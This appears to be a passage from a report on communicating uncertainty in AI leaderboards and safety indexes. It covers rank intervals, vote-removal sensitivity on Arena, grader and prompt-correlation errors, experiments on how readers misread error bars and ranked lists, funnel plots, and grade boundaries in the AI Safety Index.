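Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate rank intervals by testing every pair of models for a significant difference on the same benchmark items. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. In a table of ten, a model with two others significantly above it and three significantly below could rank anywhere from third to seventh.

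Making many comparisons increases the risk of false findings. If 45 models were all equally good, on average a 5% test would make each one look significantly better or worse than about two others. The researchers therefore use Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

They also applied the method to Arena's votes, using differences between ratings in place of paired test results. The data covered 45 models with more than 2,000 votes each, all from 2025 or earlier. These are some of the results:

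| Rank | Model | Rating | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,126 | 1 |
| 2 | o3 | 1,083 | 2 to 7 |
| 8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,064 | 4 to 8 |
| 13 | DeepSeek V3 | 1,030 | 9 to 20 |
| 24 | Grok 3 Mini (high) | 1,005 | 17 to 29 |
| 44 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 900 | 41 to 45 |

The 45 intervals span about eight positions on average, and only the leader's covers a single position. Yet the table's rankability, estimated from the published ratings and margins, is above 0.99. The votes separate strong models from weak ones very well but often can't separate models close in rank, so a difference of two or three places may mean little even when rankability is high.

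Arena has ranked one model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. This rule is too strict for a single pair, but some extra strictness is appropriate when each model is compared with 44 others. That is probably why the intervals Neuhof and Benjamini calculated match Arena's own ranges for about half of the models and are only a little wider for most of the rest.

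Resampling, the simpler method, can fail when models are equally good. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% when some were. Two tied models usually get different scores by chance, and resampling starts from those scores, so it treats part of the gap as real. The pairwise method's intervals contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases. Ties matter on safety leaderboards because several leading models may refuse nearly every harmful request.

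A rank interval for one test doesn't show how a model would rank on another. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini could not separate any of 15 models in abstract algebra, but the same models fell into distinct groups in macroeconomics. They therefore also calculate prediction intervals, which estimate a model's rank on a new task of the same general kind. More questions per subject don't necessarily narrow these intervals, because a model may really be better at some subjects than others.

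Readers need to check an interval's confidence level. The prediction intervals for MMLU, and those for a leaderboard of models that analyze tables of data, are guaranteed at only the 45% level, not the familiar 95%. A safety leaderboard could use prediction intervals to estimate how models would rank on a harm it hasn't tested, but only if that harm resembles those it has tested, which is hard to know in advance.

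### How few votes can change first place

A confidence interval reflects how much a result would vary if chance had selected different data. Huang and colleagues instead looked for the few votes that matter most. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates all the ratings to confirm that the order has changed. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two moved one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version.

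In those two votes, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results have the most influence on Arena's Bradley-Terry ratings. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating 19 times as much as a win raises it, so one careless or eccentric vote against a strong model can outweigh many ordinary votes.

Confidence intervals make the ranking less fragile but don't solve the problem. When models with overlapping intervals shared a rank, removing 29 votes still changed which models ranked first. Rankings from other datasets were sturdier. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the carefully prepared questions and expert judges explain this, but MT-bench also compared only six models, so the gaps between them may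 have been larger.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, by Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), extends this work to added and reversed votes. On the same Arena data, the researchers changed which model ranked first by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Huang and colleagues needed to remove only two, perhaps because the two searches differ. Both searches use approximations, so they show that a few votes are enough but may not find the smallest number.

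Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that the broad order was stable, although first place was fragile. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes lowered Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, only from 1 to about 0.985. With 64 models, this means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order.

These findings are easy to overstate, because votes lost by accident would not be exactly the two most damaging ones. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, or about 575 votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In a basketball dataset, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. The low numbers are mostly a sign that the top two entries were nearly tied, which a good interval for their difference would also show. They matter more when someone is trying to manipulate the ranking, because that person can choose which votes to cast.

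Arena now has about 160 times as many votes as the dataset in these studies, so changing the leader would probably take more votes. But first place may still be uncertain. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points. If both ratings had a margin of error of 6 points, like the fourth-place model in one snapshot, the margin of error for their difference would be about 8.5 points, which is larger than the lead.

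A similar check is easy to run on a benchmark that counts failures. In the paired example above, B failed 15 more prompts than A, so removing 16 of the prompts that only B failed would reverse their order. If removing one or two prompts were enough, the benchmark's makers could read those prompts and decide whether the ranking should depend on them.

### Errors that the intervals leave out

All these intervals account only for error from a limited sample. Larger samples make them narrower, even when the test has other faults that more data can't fix. For example, Oyarhoseini and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty measures don't account for biased judges or connections between prompts.

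The choice of prompts can make the effective sample much smaller than the number of prompts. Suppose that a set of 500 prompts consists of 100 scenarios in five wordings each. If a model always passes or fails all five wordings together, the makers have only 100 independent results. For a failure rate of 12%, the correct margin is then 6.4 points, instead of the 2.8 points for 500 independent results. Real answers to different wordings will agree only partly, so the correct margin will lie between the two. The Systemic Risk Index scores several versions of each item, so any intervals for it should resample whole items rather than single responses. Even then, the intervals would not account for types of harm that the makers left out.

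Automated graders make mistakes too. If a grader is equally harsh on every model, it may distort the scores without changing their order. But suppose it makes no mistakes about model B and wrongly marks 4% of model A's safe answers as harmful, perhaps because A writes long warnings that mention the danger. A's measured failure rate rises from 12% to 15.5%, which puts A behind B, whose rate is 15%. Testing more prompts would only make the wrong order look more certain. Similarly, Ranstam and Robertsson cite a simulation in which hospital rankings for hip surgery became unreliable when only 2% to 3% of repeat operations were misclassified. Leaderboard makers can estimate such errors by having people check a random sample of the grader's decisions for each model.

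Test settings include the wording of instructions, the tools a model can use and how long it may reason. Changing them can alter the order far more than sampling error does. In the Systemic Risk Index, Qwen 3.7 Flash narrowly led GPT-5.6 Sol but fell far behind it in simulated deployments. An uncertainty interval calculated from either setting alone would not reflect this change. Evaluators can show the effect of settings by testing several reasonable ones and reporting the spread. For MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini averaged results over 100 variations of the prompts. Averaging reduces the influence of any single wording but hides how much the wording matters.

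Disagreement among the expert reviewers is the main source of uncertainty in the AI Safety Index. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 points over Alibaba Cloud could mean that all seven reviewers considered the companies nearly equal, or that they disagreed strongly but their differences cancelled out. Readers can't tell which, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

Suppose, for example, that all seven reviewers graded both companies in all six domains, giving 42 pairs of grades. If the gap within each pair had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the margin of error for the overall difference would be 1.96 × 0.5 / √42, or 0.15 points, which is 15 times Z.ai's lead. For the lead of 0.01 to exceed its margin of error, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.03, a tenth of the smallest step between two grades. The true margin could be even wider, because a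 reviewer who is harsh on a company in one domain may be harsh on it in others. The seven experts were also chosen rather than randomly sampled, so we can't use this kind of calculation to work out what a different panel would have decided.

Earlier editions are only a rough guide to the index's stability. In the institute's December 2025 edition, Z.ai led Alibaba Cloud by 0.14 points. The top three companies' scores changed by no more than 0.07 between the two editions, but xAI fell from fourth place (1.17) to seventh (0.65). Some of these changes reflect new events and new indicators, so they don't measure how much the reviewers disagree.

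The institute could show how much the reviewers disagreed without naming anyone. It could publish the range of grades in each domain, or the number of reviewers who rated Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud. It could also recalculate the table seven times, leaving out a different reviewer each time, and list two companies as tied if their order changed in any version.

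## Showing uncertainty so that readers see it

An uncertainty interval can correct a reader's belief only if the reader notices it and understands what it describes. In experiments, many people ignored how much results vary, and some displays of uncertainty made differences look more important than they were. The experiments used sports, medical and economic data rather than AI leaderboards.

### What leaderboards show now

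Arena has printed both a margin of error and a range of possible ranks beside each model's rating. The overview of the Systemic Risk Index lists scores to one decimal place without an interval, even for the near tie between xAI and Z.ai. The AI Safety Index prints averages to two decimal places, and readers cannot calculate an interval themselves because the underlying grades are confidential.

When none of its attacks broke a model, FAR.AI showed the uncertainty simply, by giving a lower limit for the cost of a successful attack instead of an exact figure.

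Leaderboard makers can also put the intervals on a second page, one click away. Whether this hides the uncertainty depends on what the first page shows, as the Swiss study of hospital comparisons below illustrates.

### Precise averages and unpredictable results

A confidence interval shows how precisely the data determine an average. It doesn't show how much individual results vary around that average, which is the purpose of a prediction interval. If individual results follow a bell curve with average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the 95% intervals from $n$ results are approximately

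$$\text{confidence interval} = \bar{x} \pm 1.96\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{prediction interval} = \bar{x} \pm 1.96\,\sigma$$

More data make the confidence interval as narrow as the makers like, but the prediction interval stays about the same.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) tested whether readers confuse uncertainty about an average with variation in individual outcomes. The study asked 2,351 American online workers to imagine sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that traveled 104 meters on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 meters, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. With 1,000 slides of each boulder,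 the confidence intervals extended about 0.9 meters either side of the average, and the prediction intervals extended 30 meters.

Participants who saw confidence intervals estimated that the special boulder would win 86% of the time. Those who saw prediction intervals estimated 67%, which was still too high but much closer. The first group was also willing to pay an average of 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder, compared with 50 in the second group, although it was worth only 17.5 to someone maximizing expected winnings. When the caption described both kinds of interval, the gap narrowed to 72 versus 54.

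A second experiment, with 1,830 participants in the analysis, added two displays. One drew the confidence intervals on an axis wide enough for the prediction intervals, which made the gap between the boulders look small. The other was a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation whose frames each showed one possible slide of each boulder. People offered 88 Ice Dollars after seeing ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the wider axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. Confidence intervals also made it hard to tell a small advantage from a large one. When the special boulder's true chance of winning rose from 57% to 76%, estimates from people who saw confidence intervals rose by only 3 percentage points, compared with 10 for prediction intervals or the animation.

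Experts, too, overestimate the effects of treatments when a chart shows only the uncertainty in the average. Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) found this in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, which ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Charts that also showed individual variation led to more accurate judgments. Leaving out intervals doesn't solve the problem. Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Putting scientific results in perspective*, found that people can greatly overestimate a treatment when they see only the difference between two averages, and that adding confidence intervals can make this worse.

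Readers of a safety leaderboard could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a model fails 12% of 100,000 test prompts. The margin of error is only 0.2 percentage points, but the model fails about one prompt in eight, and the narrow interval doesn't help a user predict whether the next conversation will go wrong. Differences between models can mislead readers in the same way. In the earlier example of two models tested on the same 500 prompts, model A was probably safer than model B, but they had the same result on 465 prompts and A did worse on 10 of the others.

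On Arena, a model with a 49-point lead has a 57% chance of winning a vote. People who saw confidence intervals in the boulder experiment imagined a chance of 86%, which would require a 315-point lead on Arena. Two short error bars with a clear gap between them might therefore persuade readers that voters nearly always prefer the higher-rated model, when they prefer it only slightly more than half the time.

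Replacing confidence intervals with prediction intervals would create problems for readers who need to compare averages. Hofman and colleagues focused on people making decisions for themselves, but they acknowledge that policymakers may care more about the average. Over a million requests like those in the test, model B's failure rate of 15% would produce 30,000 more harmful answers than model A's 12%. A regulator should care about that difference even though most users would never notice it. To check whether the difference is real, the regulator needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two failure rates.

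Prediction intervals don't suit tests with only two outcomes. A single answer is either harmful or not, so the interval for almost any model that sometimes fails would have to include both outcomes. A count works better, such as "out of 100 requests like these, model A fails about 12 and model B about 15."

### Judging by distance alone

Even when a chart shows how much results vary, readers may look only at the distance between the averages. Kale, Kay and Hullman tested this in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), using a fantasy sports team. Their 622 participants saw the team's predicted scores with and without a new player, estimated how often the team would do better with them, and decided whether to pay for the new player. Each participant saw one of four displays: intervals containing 95% of possible scores, smooth curves, rows of dots that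 each stood for a 5% chance, or animations of randomly drawn scores. The averages were marked in half of the trials.

The researchers drew every chart on the same axis but made the scores vary three times as much in some charts as in others. The distance between the averages was therefore an unreliable guide to how often the team would do better with the new player. A gap of about 8 points meant 95% of the time when scores varied little, but a gap of about 9 points meant only 72% when they varied a lot.

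The researchers then asked participants how they had used the charts. Of the 442 who gave informative answers, 62% described judging the distance between the two sets of scores without mentioning how spread out the scores were. Only 8% said they judged distance relative to spread. Some people may have taken the spread into account without saying so, but the errors in participants' estimates were also consistent with ignoring it. Marking the averages generally made decisions slightly worse but had a negligible effect on estimates.

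If readers compare models by the distance between them on a chart, the designer's choice of axis can determine what they believe. Only 26 points separated Arena's top ten models in November 2026. An axis from 1,500 to 1,530 would put first and tenth place at opposite ends of the chart, while an axis from 0 to 1,600 would make all ten models look the same. Neither chart would show that voters only slightly prefer the first model to the tenth. A designer could show this by printing a scale beside the chart that marks 70 points as the lead at which a model wins 60% of votes.

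A display that improves estimates may not improve decisions. In the fantasy sports experiment, the rows of dots led to the least biased estimates, but other displays led to the least biased decisions about whether to pay. Leaderboard makers should therefore test whether readers choose a suitable model, not just whether they can answer questions about the chart.

### A ranking read into a plot of intervals

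The closest of these experiments to a real leaderboard concerns Swiss hospitals. Since 2011, Switzerland has published comparisons of how often patients in each hospital fall or develop pressure injuries, adjusted for differences between patients. The chart is a caterpillar plot, which shows each hospital as a vertical interval, sorted from best to worst, and the national average as a horizontal line. It supports only three conclusions about a hospital. The hospital is significantly better or worse than average if its whole interval lies on the better or worse side of the line. If the interval crosses the line, the data don't distinguish the hospital from the average.

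Bernet, Flückiger and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a new design solution*, interviewed 14 people who work with such data in hospitals, government, insurance and other organizations. The interviews showed that users often find their own hospital in the plot and compare its position with those to its left and right, reading a ranking into a chart that doesn't support one. The plot doesn't print ranks, so the sorted order was apparently enough to suggest them.

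The researchers designed a replacement that shows each hospital as a symbol colored green for better than average, gray for average and red for worse. A second display shows the intervals and past results for any hospital the user selects. They then randomly assigned 200 hospital directors, quality managers and other staff to see a still image of either the old plot or the new design.

| Question | Correct with the old plot | Correct with the new design |
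|---|---|---|
| How many hospitals are better than average? | 23.4% | 72.6% |
| How many are worse than average? | 14.9% | 66.0% |
| Is the example hospital average? | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| All three | 12.8% | 55.7% |
| Does the example hospital need to act? | 54.3% | 45.3% |

People counted the unusual hospitals much more accurately with the new design. But 38.7% of those who saw it wrongly concluded that the average hospital needed to act, compared with 22.3% of those who saw the old plot. Bernet and colleagues suggest that the extra information about past results influenced them. The "correct" answer is also debatable. One interviewee said that "average is fine, but it would be better to be good", and an average hospital can still have reasons to improve.

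The trial doesn't show that intervals were the problem with the old plot. The old plot also lacked color and a full legend, which might have helped on their own. The two groups had different numbers of below-average hospitals to count, 14 in the old plot and 10 in the new one. Only 200 of the 611 people invited completed the survey, so the results may not represent everyone who uses these comparisons.

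Even so, the study gives leaderboard makers a reason to put detailed intervals behind a click, provided that the first page already reflects the uncertainty. The Swiss design's first page showed a hospital as green or red only if its interval excluded the average. If a leaderboard instead shows exact ranks on the first page and puts the intervals behind a click, readers who don't click won't see how uncertain the ranks are.

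### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Leaderboard makers may fear that showing uncertainty will make people trust their results less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) investigated this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, participants read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The drop with a range could have been due to chance. Across all four experiments, a range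 lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. Verbal warnings lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people who produced it by 0.21.

The BBC experiment had similar results for ranges. Some readers of a news article saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, while others also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

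Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries. Adding a range to the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the warning clearly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. But in an earlier study they cite, people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

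Ranges may do little damage to trust partly because people take little notice of them. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, 2,309 British participants rated estimates of COVID-19 deaths as no more uncertain with a range than without one. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain a number seemed. If this is true of leaderboards, a score with a margin of 2 points may seem about as uncertain as one with a margin of 10. Readers might notice the difference more in a table, where they can compare wide and narrow ranges, but these experiments didn't test that.

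Some loss of trust is also desirable. For example, readers should have little confidence in the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the AI Safety Index, so a display that lowers their confidence is working as intended. Makers should worry about readers losing trust in them, but numerical ranges seem unlikely to cause this. Makers should be more careful with vague notes such as "small differences may not be meaningful", which resemble the verbal warnings. A note that gives a number, such as "differences of less than 9 points may be due to chance", is more useful and probably reduces trust less.

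### Four ways to show one small table

Which display works best depends on the kind of uncertainty and the judgment readers have to make, according to the research reviewed in *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error*. On a leaderboard, the judgment is usually about order. Suppose that four models each face 1,000 different prompts, with these results:

| Model | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval | Rank interval | Tied group | First in simulated draws |
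|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.2% | 1 to 2 | 1 | 93% |
| B | 5.4% | 4.0% to 6.8% | 1 to 3 | 1 and 2 | 7% |
| C | 7.0% | 5.4% to 8.6% | 2 to 3 | 2 | Under 1% |
| D | 12.0% | 10.0% to 14.0% | 4 | 3 | Under 1% |

The rank intervals come from the pairwise method of Neuhof and Benjamini. Models share a tied group if the method's tests don't detect a difference between them. The last column comes from simulated draws like those used for the fertility clinics.

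Error bars would show the confidence intervals as lines around each score. They are familiar, and they make it obvious that D is much worse than the others. But readers have to compare every pair of models to work out the order, which takes six comparisons for four models and 45 for ten. They may also assume that two models are equally safe if their intervals overlap. The Swiss plot was a chart of this type, and few people read it correctly, even though they only had to compare each interval with a fixed line.

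Rank intervals show the uncertainty in the order directly, so a reader can see that B might be first or third without comparing any lines. But they don't show how far apart the models' failure rates are. D's fourth place looks like the next step after C, although D failed 1.7 times as often. Printing the failure rate beside the rank interval would show that gap. None of the experiments described here tested whether readers understand rank intervals, so the case for them rests on reasoning alone.

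Tied groups are the closest to the new Swiss design, which also sorted entries into a few categories. But the Swiss design compared every hospital with the same average. A leaderboard compares models with each other, so ties don't always form neat groups. In this example, the data can't separate A from B or B from C, but they do separate A from C. Putting all three in one group would hide A's advantage over C, and separating B from C would suggest a difference the data don't establish. Listing B in both groups is accurate but harder to read, especially in a table of 40 models.

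Animated draws would show the table repeatedly, each time with a new set of plausible failure rates. The published order would appear in about 86% of frames, and B would rank above A in one or two frames out of 20. Readers could judge how secure first place is by watching how often it changes.

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) provide the best evidence for animation in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*. They assigned 288 online workers to animated draws, error bars or violin plots, which show how common each value is by the width of a shape. Participants saw measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater and estimated how often there was more of chemical B than chemical A. Their estimates were off by an average of 9 to 13 percentage points with animation, depending on the data, compared with 38 to 60 points with error bars. Participants also judged how often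 B was the largest of three chemicals, which is similar to judging how secure first place is. The average error on that task was 14 points with animation and 36 with error bars.

Animation can also show whether two results tend to rise and fall together, which separate error bars can't. In two of the tasks, the chemicals' averages were 5 units apart and their standard deviations were 15. B was larger 59% of the time when the chemicals varied independently, but 85% of the time when they were strongly correlated. The error bars were the same length in both cases. The same problem arises when models are tested on the same prompts, since their failure rates tend to rise and fall together. An animation that resamples the prompts and recalculates every score would show how stable the ranking is.

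Later experiments were less favorable to animation. Hofman and colleagues found no significant difference between animated draws and prediction intervals in estimates of the boulder's chance of winning. They suspect that an easier question, asked first, helped their participants do better with static intervals by making it clear that the answer had to be above 50%. Kale and colleagues also found that animation didn't reliably improve estimates compared with intervals or curves. All three studies animated individual results, not the average scores that a leaderboard ranks, and only the seawater study compared more than two options.

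Animating individual answers would work badly for rare failures. Participants in the seawater study watched a median of 89 frames per screen. If each frame showed one answer from each model, 89 frames would contain about four failures by A and five by B, too few for a viewer to tell which was safer. A screenshot of an animation also captures only a single frame, so a journalist who captured one with B on top would publish the wrong order.

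Fading or blurring the less certain scores is probably a poor choice. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error* describes a study in which most teachers found blur and color shading confusing as signs of uncertainty in test scores. The shading either didn't affect their decisions or made their interpretations worse.

For a table like this one, the first page could reasonably show each model's failure rate and rank interval, with a note that A ranked first in 93% of simulated draws. Readers could click through to the confidence intervals and the results for each pair of models. A screenshot of the first page would still show that B might be the safest of the four.

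## Presenting scores as ranks, grades or pass marks

Many leaderboards turn their scores into ranks, grades or pass marks, which readers can take in faster than a column of decimals. A grade stands for a range of scores, called a grade band. A pass mark is a fixed level that a model meets or fails, whatever the others score. For the four models whose failure rates and rank intervals appeared in the earlier example, a leaderboard's makers might choose these bands and this pass mark:

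| Model | Failure rate | Rank | Grade (Good below 5%, Fair up to 10%, Poor above) | Pass mark of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 1 | Good | Pass |
| B | 5.4% | 2 | Fair | Pass |
| C | 7.0% | 3 | Fair | Fail |
| D | 12.0% | 4 | Poor | Fail |

Ranks show the order of the models, but not how often each one fails or how large the gaps between them are. If every model failed twice as often, the ranks would stay the same, but three of the four grades would be Poor and no model would pass.

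Grades show roughly how well a model scored, but models with similar scores can get different grades if a boundary falls between them. A and B get different grades for a gap of 1.4 percentage points, while B and C share a grade despite a gap of 1.6. The pass mark shows only whether a model fails less than 6% of the time, so readers can't see that A did better than B or that C did better than D.

### How a position in the list sways choices

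Ranking options makes people more likely to choose the top one, even when the ranking adds no information. Jinseok Chun and Richard Larrick showed this in seven studies in *Ranked lists skew decision-makers' choices toward top option* (2021). In one study, participants chose among six restaurants, one of which had the highest overall rating and another the highest food rating. All participants saw ratings for food, service and overall quality, and some also saw a ranking that they knew was based only on the overall ratings. The ranking raised the share who chose the top-ranked restaurant from 30% to 42%.

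The effect also appeared when people chose gyms, drain cleaners and job candidates, and even when the list ran from "#3" to "#8". Chun and Larrick found that participants spent more time reading about the top option, so they learned its strengths and overlooked those of the others. Readers of a safety leaderboard may do the same. Claude Opus 4.7 leads the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, and a reader who concentrates on it could easily miss that GPT-5.5 did better on three of the index's six tests.

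People also exaggerate the importance of round numbers. *The Top-Ten Effect* (Isaac and Schindler, 2014) reports six studies in which consumers mentally divided long lists into groups such as the top 10 and top 25. A rise from 11th to 10th impressed them more than a rise from 10th to 9th. *The Psychology Of Business School Rankings* (Isaac, 2023) describes the same pattern in data on prospective business students. Their interest in a school grew much more when it crossed a round number, such as from 26th to 24th, than when it made a larger move that crossed none, such as from 24th to 21st.

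Studies of college applications suggest how large these effects are, though they disagree about the cause. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, used natural experiments in the *U.S. News* college rankings and found that rising one place increased a college's applications by 1 percentage point. Reback and Alter found that being in the *U.S. News* top 25 was associated with 6% to 10% more applications, but that exact rank did not predict the number, according to the American Educational Research Association's *University Rankings Influence Number and Competitiveness of Applicants*. Because their result is only an association, it is weaker evidence that the ranking itself caused the increase.

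The best evidence that applicants respond to a cutoff in a ranking comes from research on colleges by Hickman, of the University of Idaho. Applications fell by 2% to 6% when a college moved from just inside the top 50 to just outside it, with no matching drop in quality. But the first page of the printed *U.S. News* guide also ended at number 50, so some students may not have turned the page. An AI safety leaderboard that shows ten models above a "show more" button would also combine a round number with a page break.

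A cutoff at a round number, such as the top ten, can be more precise than the data behind it. In Neuhof and Benjamini's analysis of 45 Arena models, DeepSeek V3 ranked 13th, but its rank interval ran from 9th to 20th, so it was unclear from the votes whether it belonged in the top ten. Leaderboard makers who have to shorten a list could end it at a large gap in the scores instead.

The length of a list also affects how people judge a rank. *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations* (Barnea, Moon and Silverman, 2026) reports eight experiments in which people judged an entry mainly by its distance from first place. Participants preferred to hire someone ranked 3rd of 12 employees over someone ranked 6th of 24, although both were in the same relative position. More than 4,400 people took part, according to Bocconi University's *Second out of 8 or Fourth out of 16*, and managers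 with hiring experience showed the same preference. The preference disappeared when the managers saw percentiles instead of ranks.

A longer list can also make the same rank look better. Poets&Quants' *Revisiting the Psychology of Rankings* (2024) describes research by Lee, Cai and Bagchi in which people rated *The Godfather*, second on a list of 250 films, more highly when they saw the top 20 than when they saw only the top 3. The two findings are compatible because readers give some weight to a list's length, but not enough to make 6th of 24 look as good as 3rd of 12.

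This gives a developer a reason to prefer a table of companies to a table of models. The Systemic Risk Index covers nine companies and 18 models, and ranking third of nine will probably impress readers more than ranking sixth of 18. None of these studies involved AI, and choosing a restaurant is very different from assessing a company's safety. But the effects appeared for products, colleges and job candidates, so they probably occur with safety leaderboards too.

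### League tables and funnel plots

Hospital rankings and AI leaderboards are usually league tables, which are lists sorted from best to worst. Statisticians have proposed the funnel plot as an alternative. It shows each hospital as a dot. Dots further to the right represent hospitals that treated more patients, and for a measure such as deaths, higher dots represent worse results. A horizontal line marks a benchmark, such as an outside target or the overall average. Two curves, called control limits, mark the range that contains 95% of results from hospitals performing exactly at the benchmark. Chance affects results less as the number of patients grows, so the curves move closer together toward the right, like a funnel on its side.

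According to *Benchmarking survival outcomes*, the idea came from Spiegelhalter, who also helped develop the rank intervals for fertility clinics. *Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004* traces the method to statistical process control, a set of techniques for monitoring and improving processes, and mentions that it has been used to compare British heart surgeons.

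For failure rates, the limits come from the earlier formula for a 95% confidence interval, with the benchmark rate in place of the model's own. If the benchmark rate is 10%, the limits are 4.1% and 15.9% for 100 prompts, and 8.8% and 11.2% for 2,500. A league table would put a model that fails 14% of 100 prompts below one that fails 12% of 2,500, although only the second is outside its limits and therefore clearly worse than the benchmark.

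In *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots*, Anell, Hagberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether the way hospital results are displayed changes what people decide. They randomly assigned 221 administrative and clinical decision-makers in Swedish health care to see either league tables or funnel plots. Each participant looked at four measures of cancer care, with 12 to 16 hospitals per measure. For each hospital, participants could recommend no action, a request for more information, or an intervention.

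People who saw league tables suggested action in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for those who saw funnel plots, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The actions were more appropriate on average with funnel plots, but people who saw them also failed more often to react when a hospital needed attention.

This trial is the most direct evidence that a sorted list can change decisions as well as impressions. A league table always has a bottom, even if every hospital is equally good and the order is pure chance, and a person looking for problems will naturally start there. But a funnel plot differs from a league table in more than its lack of a sorted order. It also has control limits, for example, so the trial can't show whether removing the ranks alone would have been enough to change decisions.

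The missed problems probably result from the limits. *The Importance of Integrating Clinical Relevance and Statistical Significance* (Lindmark, van Rompaye and colleagues, 2016) used simulations based on 18,309 stroke patients in 76 Swedish hospitals to test the common practice of flagging a hospital only if its 95% confidence interval excludes the national average. The method caught about a quarter of the hospitals it should have flagged (sensitivity 0.252) and left about 99% of the others unflagged (specificity 0.991).

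Suppose 20 of 100 hospitals have a real problem. At these rates, the method would flag about five of the 20 and probably one or none of the other 80. Almost every flag would be justified, but about 15 problems would go unnoticed. Lindmark and colleagues found that requiring less statistical confidence caught more problems with a relatively small increase in false alarms.

How strongly a safety leaderboard should encourage action depends on the action. If a regulator uses the table to decide which models to test further, a false alarm wastes some of the testers' time, while a missed problem could lead to serious harm. A league table may then be useful because it tends to provoke action. If the regulator will fine a company or withdraw its product, a funnel plot is more appropriate because it encourages caution.

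Funnel plots would also need some adaptation. Most benchmarks give every model the same number of prompts, so the dots would form a vertical line and the funnel would shrink to a single pair of limits. Funnel plots are better suited to data with varying sample sizes, such as Arena's votes or incident reports. Comparing models with an outside target would also be more informative than comparing them with the average, because if every model is dangerous, a model close to the average is dangerous too.

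### Grade boundaries in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes both a score and a letter grade for each company. Its letters follow the American grade-point system, in which a C+ is worth 2.3, a C 2.0 and a C- 1.7. The institute uses these values as minimum scores, so a company needs at least 2.3 for a C+. All 24 overall grades in its last three editions fit this rule.

In July 2026, OpenAI scored 2.28 and received a C, just 0.02 short of a C+. The Future of Life Institute had given it 2.31 and a C+ in December 2025. The table compares all the companies' results, and its last column shows the July grade each would have received if the institute had rounded to the nearest letter value:

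| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score | July grade with rounding to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | D |
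| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | D- |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) | | F |

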